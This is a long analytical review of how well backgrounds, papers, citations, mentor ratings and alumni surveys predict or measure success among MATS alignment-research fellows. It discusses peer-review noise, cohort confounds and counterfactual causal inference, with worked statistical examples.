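The best evidence that something predicts success comes from science. Daniel and Todd rely mainly on a model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to the records of 2,887 physicists. The model treats a paper's citations as the product of the scientist's ability and luck. Luck accounts for most of the variation between single papers, but it averages out over a career, so ability explains much of the difference between scientists. An estimate of ability from a scientist's early papers predicts Nobel prizes better than the number of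 papers does, and the number of papers predicts them barely better than chance.

These predictions are still often wrong. Predictions from a scientist's first 20 papers were off by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of those with long and productive careers. Most former MATS fellows have published only one or two papers, if any. The model also counts the citations a paper has received after ten years, so an estimate based on someone's first six years of work isn't available until year sixteen.

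In mathematics, an earlier predictor is a person's score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each additional point, out of 42, is associated with 2.6% more publications in mathematics and 4.5% more citations, which compounds to about 55% more citations for ten points. Daniel and Todd note that the relation is almost as strong among participants from the same year who took their doctorates at the same university. This suggests that the score reflects more than access to a good department, but the finding covers only success in mathematics.

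People who replied to the review on an online forum disputed how much it implied. One argued that researchers tend to cite whichever paper is already popular, so a slightly better paper can get far more citations. Another asked whether anyone can predict exceptional results, given that venture capitalists have enormous resources and still spread their investments. A third pointed to a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. Of the inventions with its highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. One reader of the discussion thought this suggested that the raters could pick out the top 2% but could hardly distinguish among the next 18%.

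MATS, by contrast, hopes to identify the applicants who are unlikely to do well, and regards ranking within the top fifth as largely guesswork. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied doctoral programmes that combine medicine and research. They found that applicants' metrics did not predict how students did in the programmes or how much research they did later, even when the comparison was limited to the top and bottom fifths. But all of these students had been admitted, so range restriction may account for part of the result.

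Daniel and Todd became slightly less confident that predictable differences of this size are widespread, though they still think it often makes sense to act as if they exist. 80,000 Hours recommends that employers in such fields invest heavily in selection. That is reasonable when the potential gains are large, but the recommendation doesn't specify which backgrounds to select, and the samples in alignment research are far too small to show this.

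### Unequal time to publish

Combining cohorts would give a larger sample. Mentors rated 370 fellows in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, nearly twice the 194 needed to find a correlation of 0.2. But combining them only works if the cohorts are comparable.

Publication rates clearly aren't comparable across cohorts. In cohort 5.0, 14 of 26 fellows had published, compared with 12 of 87 in cohort 9.0. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* attributes most of the apparent decline to time, since fellows from 9.0 had had about six months to publish, while those from 6.0 had had about two years.

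The cohorts also differ in whom they include, because MATS assigns each fellow to the latest cohort they took part in. Cohorts with names ending in .1 appear to be the funded extensions, so cohort 5.0 would contain mainly the fellows who didn't continue, while 9.0 contains everyone because its extension isn't in the data yet. Combining each cohort with its extension gives a fairer comparison.

| Cohort | Published, last seen in main programme | Published, last seen in extension | Published, together |
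|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% |
| 6 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| 7 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| 8 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| 9 | 12 of 87 | none yet | 14% |

The effect of time is also visible within a single cohort. In the 2025 alumni survey, 33% of respondents from cohort 8.1 had published. In the data behind the May 2026 analysis, 63% of the cohort had, even though survey respondents are probably more successful than average.

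The difference in follow-up time may not explain the whole gap. If fellows published at a constant rate, cohort 6's 76% after two years would mean about 30% after six months, twice the figure for cohort 9. But a paper takes months to write, so few people publish in the first half-year. To find out whether cohort 9 is behind, MATS would have to count the papers each earlier cohort had published by six months.

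Two equally good backgrounds can look very different if people from one have had less time to publish. Suppose 75% of fellows publish within two years and 15% within six months, whatever their background. A cohort that finished two years ago has 80 mathematicians and 20 engineers, and one that finished six months ago has 20 mathematicians and 80 engineers. Across both cohorts, 63% of the mathematicians have published, but only 27% of the engineers. The same could happen with PhDs. The doctoral share of MATS applicants rose from 20% to 28% between cohorts 6.0 and 9.0, and if the share among fellows rose too, pooling these cohorts would make doctorates look less useful than they are.

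### Changes in admission and ratings

MATS has become harder to get into. It admitted about a third of applicants in summer 2022, the first time it took open applications. By summer 2025 it was admitting about 4% of everyone who started an application, or about 7% of those who finished one. Comparing backgrounds across pooled cohorts would therefore partly compare an easier admission process with a harder one. If one background was more common in the early years, the resulting difference in outcomes would be wrongly attributed to that background.

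Mentors' ratings don't clearly show whether fellows have improved. MATS describes the ratings as remarkably stable and sees no clear jump in quality, but the share of fellows with an average rating of at least 8 was 22%, 33%, 25% and 40% in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0. The rise between the last two cohorts was 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 28. Fellows may have improved, or mentors may have become more generous. MATS also had no overall rating for cohort 9.0, so it calculated one from the four separate scores.

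Testing whether two cohorts differ before combining them is a weak safeguard when the cohorts are small. With 57 people in each, two correlations near zero have to differ by about 0.38 for the difference to be significant. If software experience had a correlation of 0.3 with performance in one cohort and none in the next, the test would usually miss the change, and the pooled correlation of about 0.15 would be wrong for both. Comparing backgrounds within each cohort and averaging the results removes differences in time and admission standards, but it still gives a single figure for a relation that may be changing.

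### Coding after 2025

The work has changed since most of these fellows applied. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

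AI systems have also carried out alignment experiments. In one test, Anthropic researchers asked a team of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours. People still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

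MATS used its coding test to select fellows in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, and its 2026 scoring still gives machine-learning and software engineering 28% of the weight. Evidence that engineers did better than mathematicians in those cohorts might be of little use in predicting who will do better now. Any advantage could shrink because AI does the coding, or grow because experienced engineers are better at spotting bad code. In 23 interviews MATS held in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders described senior engineers as far more effective with AI tools than junior ones, who often accept poor code uncritically. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for research taste (a sense of which problems and experiments are worthwhile) to rise.

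Research taste may not remain a human advantage. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong path. In November 2025, its best model chose a better step than the researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 this had risen to 64%. Because Anthropic picked only moments when people had chosen badly, the figures don't show that the models have better judgement overall, but they do show that the models improved. A mentor who chooses applicants for their taste today will wait a year or two to see how they turn out, and by then the job may have changed again.

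## What counts as success in alignment research

The common outcome measures give very different pictures of the same people. One example is the 106 former fellows in the analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey. The percentages that MATS gives for each cohort add up to these totals:

| Outcome measure | Respondents who succeeded |
|---|---|
| Works at an AI safety organisation | 101 (95%) |
| Has published since MATS | 68 (64%) |
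| Has received funding since MATS | 49 (46%) |
| Has published at a top-tier conference | 35 (33%) |

The 95% figure may be too high, since some of MATS's employer data look unreliable. If it is right, having a job in the field is a poor way to compare the backgrounds in this group, because no background could beat the average by more than five points. Publishing a paper at a top-tier conference is a better way to distinguish people, but it depends on the opinions of a few reviewers.

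### Papers

An accepted paper shows that someone finished a piece of research and that several reviewers thought it was good, though other reviewers might have disagreed. For the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the two programme chairs tested this by sending about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) looks back at the results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes how the 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with five times as many papers.

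| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Papers that both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Chance that an accepted paper also got in with the other committee | 51% | 49% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In 2014, two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on 74% of them, compared with about 64% if both had accepted papers at random. In 2021, the second committee accepted 49% of the papers that the first accepted and 15% of those that the first rejected. Suppose one fellow's only paper was accepted and another's was rejected. At the 2021 rates, a second committee would make the same two decisions only 42% of the time.

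Repeating such experiments is expensive, so *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) instead estimates how often committees would disagree, using the public reviews of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, between 2017 and 2025. Simulating two committees for each paper, it finds that they would disagree on 20–25% of decisions, with no clear trend over time. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the same method gave 21.9% for the 2021 experiment, in which the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision.

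*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found that the chance of acceptance depended on a paper's topic, even among papers with the same average reviewer score. For 2026 papers that scored about 5, the acceptance rate was 15 percentage points higher for a topic at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th. This isn't necessarily unfair, since reviewers in some areas may score more harshly and the people making the decisions may allow for it.

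A topic's acceptance rate affects how many papers a researcher publishes. Suppose two equally good researchers each submit four papers to a conference, one in a topic with a 25% acceptance rate and the other in a topic with a 40% rate. The first has a 68% chance of at least one acceptance, and the second has an 87% chance. If physicists tend to choose the first topic and software engineers the second, engineering will look like the better background.

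Counting conference papers favours people from academic machine learning, who know how to write for those conferences. It leaves out work that is published elsewhere or not at all, whether that work is good or bad. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR AI, a research organisation. Two of them complained that much of the field's work appears only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a similar site for technical work, where it gets less review. Another thought that some researchers, such as those at MIRI, had kept too many results secret.

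### Citations

Citations show whether other researchers used the work, but they take years to build up, so among recent entrants they mostly measure how long ago someone started. In figures from MATS, fellows from cohort 6 average 35 citations each, compared with 16 for cohort 7, 7 for cohort 8 and 2 for cohort 9, counting each cohort together with its funded extension.

Reviewers' scores are weak predictors of which accepted papers will be influential. Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores of 414 papers accepted in 2014 with their citations seven years later and found a correlation of only 0.05. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers had identified weak papers well but were bad at recognizing strong ones.

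Range restriction explains part of this difference, because the accepted papers' scores were closer together. If the relation among the rejected papers held for all submissions, the correlation among the accepted quarter should still be about 0.15. The observed correlation is 0.05, with an interval from about −0.05 to +0.15. Since the expected value is at the top of that interval, the conclusion about good papers is probably right, but the evidence only narrowly supports it. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

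Cortes and Lawrence warn against using top-tier publications to judge individual researchers, especially early in their careers, when a single acceptance decision can determine most of a person's record.

People who work in large and growing areas also tend to get more citations, because there are more papers to cite theirs. A citation counts the same whatever the technique is used for, so a safety technique gains citations when companies adopt it to build better products.

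### Jobs and new organisations

A job shows that an employer thought someone was worth paying. Measuring success by jobs favours people with skills that companies hire in large numbers, such as software engineering, and misses independent researchers. It also counts people as successful even if their work achieves nothing.

Hiring decisions involve a good deal of luck. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, LawrenceC (2023) argued that most applications contain too little information to judge the applicant, and that a rejection sometimes has nothing to do with the applicant, such as when the employer can't afford to hire. He was then working on evaluations of AI models at ARC, although OpenAI had twice rejected him for an internship without an interview. Beth Barnes, who ran the ARC project, told him that two managers had earlier chosen not to keep working with her.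 She also knew of a good candidate whom an employer rejected because of a clerical error and later hired.

When Barnes became a manager herself, she found that even long trials left her very uncertain. How well people did seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them. LawrenceC and Barnes both succeeded after bad evaluations, which shows that evaluators can be wrong but not how often.

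Founding an organisation takes abilities that papers don't record, such as hiring and raising money, and it favours people who already have contacts and savings. Whether it counts as a success depends on the organisation. Concern about AI safety played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and five of McLean's 17 experts thought it was probably bad that these companies exist. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

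### Mentors' ratings

Mentors see work that never becomes a paper, and they can make allowances for a project that failed through bad luck. They also judge by their own idea of good research, so their ratings favour people who work the way they do.

MATS mentors rated each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ratings that varies most between fellows and calculates its share of the total variation. Four unrelated ratings would give a share of about 25%, and four identical ones would give 100%. The share was 62% in cohort 6.0, 60% in 7.0, 66% in 8.0 and 69% in 9.0, and all four ratings had similar weights in the sum. If every pair of ratings had the same correlation r, the share would be:

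share = (1 + 3r) / 4

A share of 60% to 69% therefore corresponds to correlations of about 0.47 to 0.59. MATS attributes these correlations to a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow rates them highly on everything. Alternatively, able people may tend to be good at all four things. Ratings from a single mentor can't distinguish these explanations, but independent ratings from two mentors could help. MATS already has some of the data for this, because more than one mentor evaluated some fellows and MATS averaged their ratings.

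Mentors' ratings may reflect two qualities, although MATS concludes that they essentially reflect one. If the ratings had only one thing in common, the remaining 31% to 40% of the variation would divide fairly evenly among the other three components, at 10% to 13% each. In MATS's table, the second component accounts for 21% to 23% in every cohort, but MATS gives a figure of about 10–15% in its text and advises against interpreting it. This component may separate technical skill from commitment to AI safety, which would fit the finding that fellows with higher coding-test scores got lower ratings for mission alignment in all three cohorts.

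Reviewers also score the research plans that MATS fellows write during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares these scores with mentors' ratings and with whether the fellows later published.

| Cohort | Fellows with a plan score and mentors' ratings | Correlation of plan score with mentors' ratings | Correlation of plan score with later publication |
|---|---|---|---|
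| 7.0 | 72 | +0.23 | +0.08 |
| 8.0 | 98 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| 9.0 | 86 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

The correlations with publication are about zero. The correlations with mentors' ratings average 0.13, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.25. MATS points out that they fall from one cohort to the next, but a drop from 0.23 to 0.06 in groups this small could easily be due to chance.

MATS suggests that the plans and the ratings may measure different things, or that noise may hide a real relation. It then recommends mentors' ratings as the cleaner measure. The correlations don't support that choice, because disagreement between two measures doesn't alone show which one is flawed.

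### Peers' esteem

Reputation can reflect things that nobody writes down, such as who had the idea behind a joint paper, but it favours people who have met senior researchers and who talk well about their own ideas.

LawrenceC published unusual data from an anonymous senior AI safety researcher on how well such opinions hold up. The researcher listed people they had met before 2021, when those people were junior or new to the field. They guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time and rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since. For the 60 junior people who were already motivated by AI safety, the rating changed by an average of 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

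The average means that the researcher had been neither too generous nor too harsh overall. The standard deviation means that about a third of the ratings had moved by more than 1.37 points, which is a lot when most of them lay between 5 and 8. If the ratings were equally spread out at both times, the correlation between first impression and later opinion is:

r = 1 − d² / (2s²)

Here d is the standard deviation of the changes, 1.37, and s is the standard deviation of the ratings, which the researcher didn't report. Among plausible values, an s of 1.5 gives a correlation of 0.58, which would make a first meeting a decent guide. The correlation falls to 0.35 if s was 1.2, and to 0.06 if s was 1.0, in which case the first impressions were almost useless.

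Hindsight probably made these first impressions look more accurate than they were, because the researcher already knew how people had turned out when guessing what the earlier ratings had been. Some of the change must be real, since people improve or lose interest. The two who now seemed strongest had first struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher described themselves as "pretty bad at identifying great people from a single meeting".

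### How unreliable measurement weakens a correlation

The reliability of a measure is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same people or papers. For the average score of a NeurIPS committee, the two experiments put it at 0.55 and 0.59. Unreliable measures make real relations look weaker than they are:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

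Suppose years of research experience correlate at 0.40 with research ability. We can count the years almost perfectly, but mentors' ratings of ability have a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.40 × √0.5, or 0.28. Detecting it takes about 96 people, instead of the 47 we would need if we could measure ability perfectly. If the true correlation were 0.20, we would need about 390 people, most of the fellows MATS has ever had, instead of 194.

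The formula also applies to the research plans. If the plan scores and the mentors' ratings each had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.13 would imply a true correlation of 0.26. If the two measured exactly the same thing and were equally reliable, each would have a reliability of only 0.13, so both would be mostly noise. Either they mostly measure different things, or at least one of them is very unreliable.

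Averaging several judges' scores should make a measure more reliable, but only if the judges are independent. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for how harsh each reviewer was, about half of the variation in a single reviewer's score came from personal opinion. The average of three such reviewers should have a reliability of 3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 0.75, but the committees' reliability was only 0.55. A likely reason, which Huang describes, is that reviewers see one another's scores before settling on their own, so those on the same committee agree more than they would if they scored separately. Four ratings from one mentor could likewise be less reliable than their number suggests.

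All this assumes that the errors are random. If mentors rate graduates of famous universities more generously, the error is linked to background and can make groups appear to differ when they don't.

### What counts as progress

Most people in the field ultimately want to reduce the risk from advanced AI, but nobody can observe how much one researcher has reduced it. People instead judge researchers by whether their work looks like progress, and they disagree about what counts as progress.

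In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth argues that most people in the field choose problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when its sensors have been tampered with. She correctly sees that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob works on having AIs debate each other and gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Bob is the success if the measure is papers, funding or a job in technical research, but in Wentworth's view he has made no progress on anything likely to matter.

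Wentworth acknowledges that this selection would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones, so his example doesn't show that the field is on the wrong track. He bases that claim on separate arguments against particular research programmes.

His standard also leads him to think that getting any traction on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, and that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, doesn't provide the same general skill. He adds that the skill matters rather than the certificate, noting that he has only an undergraduate degree himself. His main example is the attendees of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, who seemed to him to see ways to approach the problems. But people who attend a theory conference have already chosen that kind of work, and physicists who tried the hard problems and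 found no way to approach them had little reason to go.

A reviewer on LessWrong replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Nobody has measured the values or probabilities involved, but suppose a researcher has a 0.5% chance of solving a hard problem worth 100 units and a 40% chance of solving an easier one worth 2 units. The expected values are 0.5 and 0.8, so the easier problem is the better choice. If solving it contributes nothing to the hard one, as Wentworth believes of most current work, it is worth 0 and the hard problem is the better choice. For a physicist with a 5% chance of solving the hard problem, it is the better choice even if the easier one is worth 2 units.

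McLean's interviews give some idea of how opinion was divided in 2023 and early 2024. Interpretability was the most popular research direction, with six votes, but two people voted against it. Four favoured testing models from the outside, and four favoured governance research or technical work that supports it. Nine thought the field relied too much on theoretical arguments. Adrià Garriga-Alonso expected several theoretical programmes, including Wentworth's, to be of little help. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's older theoretical work, saying that nobody then had capable models to experiment on, though he thought the best work was now empirical.

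McLean warns that his sample isn't representative and that people who didn't mention a view may still hold it. He approached several people at MIRI, but none was available, so the interviews probably understate support for theory. People who agree with the nine critics will tend to see engineers as the field's successes, while those who agree with Wentworth will look for successes among physicists and mathematicians.

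Some people argue that highly regarded alignment work sped up the development of dangerous AI. *What just happened?* (2026), by Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes this happening there. Researchers motivated by safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Others built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly on the theory that looking things up would make models more honest. ChatGPT drew on both, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, but he objects that people who said they wanted to advance safety ahead of capabilities ended up doing the opposite, and that the field didn't hold them to account.

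### One career by several standards

Paul Christiano is a clear success by most conventional measures. He led a team at OpenAI, did pioneering work on RLHF and founded ARC.

Ngo credits Christiano with predicting that AI would advance more gradually than others expected, but thinks his work on RLHF helped make ChatGPT possible. Christiano defends that work by arguing that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead, and that holding back would only have led to faster and more abrupt progress later. Ngo replies that people who compared outputs for OpenAI preferred those of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without it. This is good evidence that RLHF made models more useful, but it doesn't show how long other companies would have taken to adopt the method, which is what Christiano's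 impact depends on.

The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* applies yet another standard. It praises Christiano's earlier ideas, including eliciting latent knowledge, and is very enthusiastic about ARC's evaluations, though as a contribution to governance. But it is sceptical of the mathematical research Christiano had moved on to because, it argues, nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments. Wentworth, by contrast, uses eliciting latent knowledge as his example of a hard problem that most people avoid.

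Christiano has a mathematics degree, an olympiad medal and a doctorate in theoretical computer science. If a study of backgrounds codes him as a success, each of these will appear slightly more closely linked to success. The links will appear slightly weaker if the researchers count RLHF as his main contribution and consider it harmful.

### Whether the measures agree about the best and worst people

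Imperfect measures may still be good enough if they agree about the weakest and strongest people. How far they agree depends on the correlation between them. If both follow bell curves, the people in the top tenth on one measure will be distributed on the other as follows:

| Correlation between the measures | In the top tenth on the other | Above average on the other | In the bottom tenth on the other |
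|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32% | 84% | 1% |
| 0.13 | 14% | 59% | 6% |
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 10% |

At 0.50, slightly below the level of the NeurIPS committees, the two measures almost never contradict each other completely, but they still disagree about most of the top tenth. At 0.13, the level of the research plans and mentors' ratings, they agree little more than they would by chance.

The evidence is more encouraging for weaker work, since reviewers' scores predicted citations to some extent among the rejected NeurIPS papers. But the senior researcher's first impressions missed the two best of 60 people, and missing the best people is the more serious failure if a few people produce most of the value.

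People seem to agree more about ability than about results. Ngo acknowledges Christiano's "general thoughtfulness about alignment", and the sceptical essay's writer also respects Christiano. Combining several measures can reduce random error in judgements of ability, but it can't settle whether RLHF did more good than harm. If RLHF did more harm, the researchers most cited for it may have done the most damage.

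## What would have happened otherwise

A researcher's background deserves credit for their success only if they would have done worse without it. A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person, or the same job, had one thing been different. People who discuss backgrounds often mix up different counterfactuals. A student considering a PhD wants to know how they would do without one. Someone who funds a fellowship wants to know where its fellows would be if they had never attended. Anyone who cares about the whole field wants to know who would have filled a job if the person who got it hadn't applied.

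### Two outcomes for each person

Let Y(1) be a person's outcome if they take a PhD and Y(0) the same person's outcome if they don't. Each is 1 if the person becomes a research lead and 0 otherwise. The effect of the PhD on that person is:

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

A PhD's effect on becoming a lead is 1 for someone who becomes one only with the PhD and 0 for someone who would have become one anyway. If both take PhDs, both become leads, and their records look the same.

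Each person either takes a PhD or doesn't, so we see only one of the two outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers can still estimate an average effect over many people, because they see the outcome with a PhD for some people and the outcome without one for others. This works well if chance decides who takes the PhD, since the two groups will then be alike on average in everything else.

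Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Most claims that a PhD is helpful omit the alternative. Suppose a student has a 20% chance of becoming a lead after a PhD, a 25% chance after five years as an engineer at an AI lab, and a 5% chance after five years of studying alone. The PhD lowers this student's chance by 5 percentage points compared with the lab job and raises it by 15 compared with studying alone.

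### Why people with PhDs differ from the start

Admissions committees select PhD students for research ability. Money makes it easier to live as a student and to get through unpaid spells later. People who enjoy research are more likely both to start a doctorate and to stay in a research career. Ability, money and interest are therefore confounders, meaning that they affect both whether someone takes a PhD and how their research career turns out.

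In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 entrants are well placed to succeed because of their ability, money and interest, and 600 are not. A PhD raises everyone's chance of success by 5 percentage points, but the well-placed people are much more likely to do one.

| | Took a PhD | Of whom succeeded | No PhD | Of whom succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well placed | 300 | 90 (30%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |
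| Others | 100 | 10 (10%) | 500 | 25 (5%) |
| All | 400 | 100 (25%) | 600 | 50 (8.3%) |

PhD holders succeed three times as often as the others, and the gap is 16.7 points. Without their PhDs, 80 of the 400 would still have succeeded, which is 20%. The gap therefore has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the PhD + gap that would have existed anyway

16.7 = 5.0 + 11.7

The usual remedy is to compare people who were equally well placed. Within each row of the table, the gap is the correct 5 points. But nobody has a perfect record of who was well placed. Suppose researchers use a proxy such as university grades, which puts 80% of people in the right row. The gap between people with and without a PhD is then about 15 points among those with good grades and about 13 among the rest. The researchers could truthfully say they had adjusted for ability and still overestimate the effect by a factor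 of more than two.

Confounding can also hide a benefit. If AI labs hire the most able students before they start a PhD, comparing people with and without PhDs will understate how much a PhD helps.

People also choose what suits them. *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, describes a perfect doctor who knows how long each of ten cancer patients would live after surgery and after chemotherapy, and gives each the better treatment. The surgery patients live 7 years on average and the chemotherapy patients 7.4, so surgery appears to do slight harm. In fact, surgery adds 4.4 years on average for the patients who got it, and would have shortened the others' lives by 3.2 years on average. Students know something about what suits them, though less than this doctor knows about the patients. If they mostly choose whichever of a PhD or industry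 suits them better, the two groups may have similar success rates even though the choice made a large difference to each person.

### What MATS alumni said in 2024

For training programmes, most of the evidence comes from asking participants what they would have done otherwise. The 2024 MATS alumni survey, one of the more detailed examples, covered the first four programmes, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Only 72 people (46%) replied, so non-response limits this evidence too. Of the respondents, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD.

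Among respondents, 68% had published some alignment research since starting MATS, most often a post on LessWrong. Fifty-four percent had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Only 8% said that MATS had not helped them progress with employers.

The most quoted figure is that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS describes this as a share of respondents, but only 68% of respondents had published, so it is presumably a share of those who had. That would be about 38 of 49 people, or just over half of all respondents.

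MATS published only a combined figure for "probably" and "possibly", which mean very different things. If "probably" means a 75% chance and "possibly" means 25%, then between 10 and 29 of the 49 people owe their publication to MATS, depending on how many of the 38 gave each answer.

The question was also about a particular publication. A fellow who writes a paper on a mentor's idea can truthfully say that it wouldn't exist without the programme, even if they would otherwise have written a different one. MATS asked the next cohort, in winter 2023–24, what they would most likely have been doing that winter without it. About 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said alignment research with one. Another 21% would have been working at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% taking classes. These answers are better evidence than the alumni's because the fellows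 gave them at the start, before they knew how things would turn out. They suggest that over a third would have been doing some alignment research anyway.

Some alumni also described downsides to attending MATS. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, and another said that leaving for a while had slightly strained their relationship with their PhD supervisor. A third said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure the change was for the better.

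### The fellows who would have come for nothing

In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. MATS fellows received $4,800 a month at the time. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, thought this might be the most important finding in the report. She argued that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are also the most likely to have entered alignment research without it.

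This is plausible, but there are other reasons people might be willing to work unpaid. The alumni answered when they already knew what they had gained, and people will give up pay for something that helps them a lot. When MATS asked alumni why they had named low figures in an earlier survey, some mentioned savings or a job to return to, and others mentioned the free housing, food and office space. So the 30% partly consists of people who could afford to go without pay. Still, it seems likely that many of them were committed to the field before they arrived.

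If many fellows would have entered the field anyway, a programme's placement rate is a poor measure of its effect. Suppose 70% of the people one fellowship admits would have entered the field without it, and 80% do so after attending. At another, 10% would have entered without it, and 40% do so after attending. The second fellowship has half the placement rate but changes three times as many careers per hundred fellows, 30 compared with 10.

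### How well people judge their own counterfactuals

Participants might know better than any statistician what they would have done otherwise. Economists have tested this by comparing participants' beliefs about a programme's effect with estimates from programmes that assigned people at random, which makes the estimates trustworthy.

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, studied three American programmes that helped people into work. They estimated how much different kinds of participants had gained and checked whether those who gained more also gave the programme more credit. They found essentially no relation in two programmes and a modest one in the third, mainly among older participants. They suspect the relation appeared there because the question was better worded.

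Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2020), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, a study of one of the programmes, found that participants gave it more credit when they had received more intensive services, when they were doing well afterwards, and when their situation had improved since they started. These are sensible clues that a programme helped, but confounding produces them too. A talented fellow who was about to succeed anyway would see a large improvement after MATS and naturally attribute some of it to MATS.

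In *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2016) surveyed entrants to a business-plan competition whose winners received $50,000 on average. He asked winners how likely they would be, as a percentage, to be running a firm if they had lost, and how large it would be. He asked losers the same questions about winning. Winners overestimated how much winning had helped them, both in running a firm and in its size. Losers were roughly right about their chances of running a firm, though perhaps only because the true effect was close to the maximum possible, leaving little room to overestimate it. They greatly overestimated how much their firms would have grown.

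McKenzie also found that the answers couldn't show which groups of participants had benefited more. On this evidence, comparing physicists' and engineers' answers to an alumni survey wouldn't show which group gains more from a fellowship.

Nobody has checked alignment researchers' answers about how much a programme helped them against a comparison group, and MATS describes the credit that alumni gave it in its 2025 survey as their subjective view. Some researchers may still judge a programme's effect better than job seekers or small-business owners do. For example, a founder who met both co-founders at a programme has good reason to credit it.

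### Who else would have had the job

Suppose 100 alumni of a fellowship get jobs in alignment. If 60 would have got such jobs anyway, the fellowship changed 40 careers. If employers would otherwise have filled 30 of those 40 jobs with equally good people, the fellowship added 10 researchers to the field. Thomas-Walters likewise argued that a placement makes the field grow only if the person wouldn't have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the role.

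Such displacement also undermines randomised experiments, the comparisons that statisticians trust most. If 20 equally good applicants compete for 10 jobs, each has a 50% chance without training. If a programme trains 10 of them at random and employers prefer trained people, all 10 jobs go to trained applicants. The success rate is then 100% with training and 0% without, although the number employed hasn't changed. The usual methods assume that treating one person doesn't alter the outcomes of others, as Causal Inference: The Mixtape explains, but here it does.

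In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) tested for this in France by randomly varying the proportion of young job seekers in each local labour market who received help finding work. After eight months, those who had received help were significantly more likely to have a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly at the expense of people who had received no help, especially where participants competed mainly with other educated workers. Overall, Crépon and colleagues found very little net benefit.

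Educated people also compete for few places in alignment. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, three or four times McAleese's count of everyone in technical AI safety. She thinks the field lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers more than junior researchers. If she is right, another capable candidate would have been available for many junior posts.

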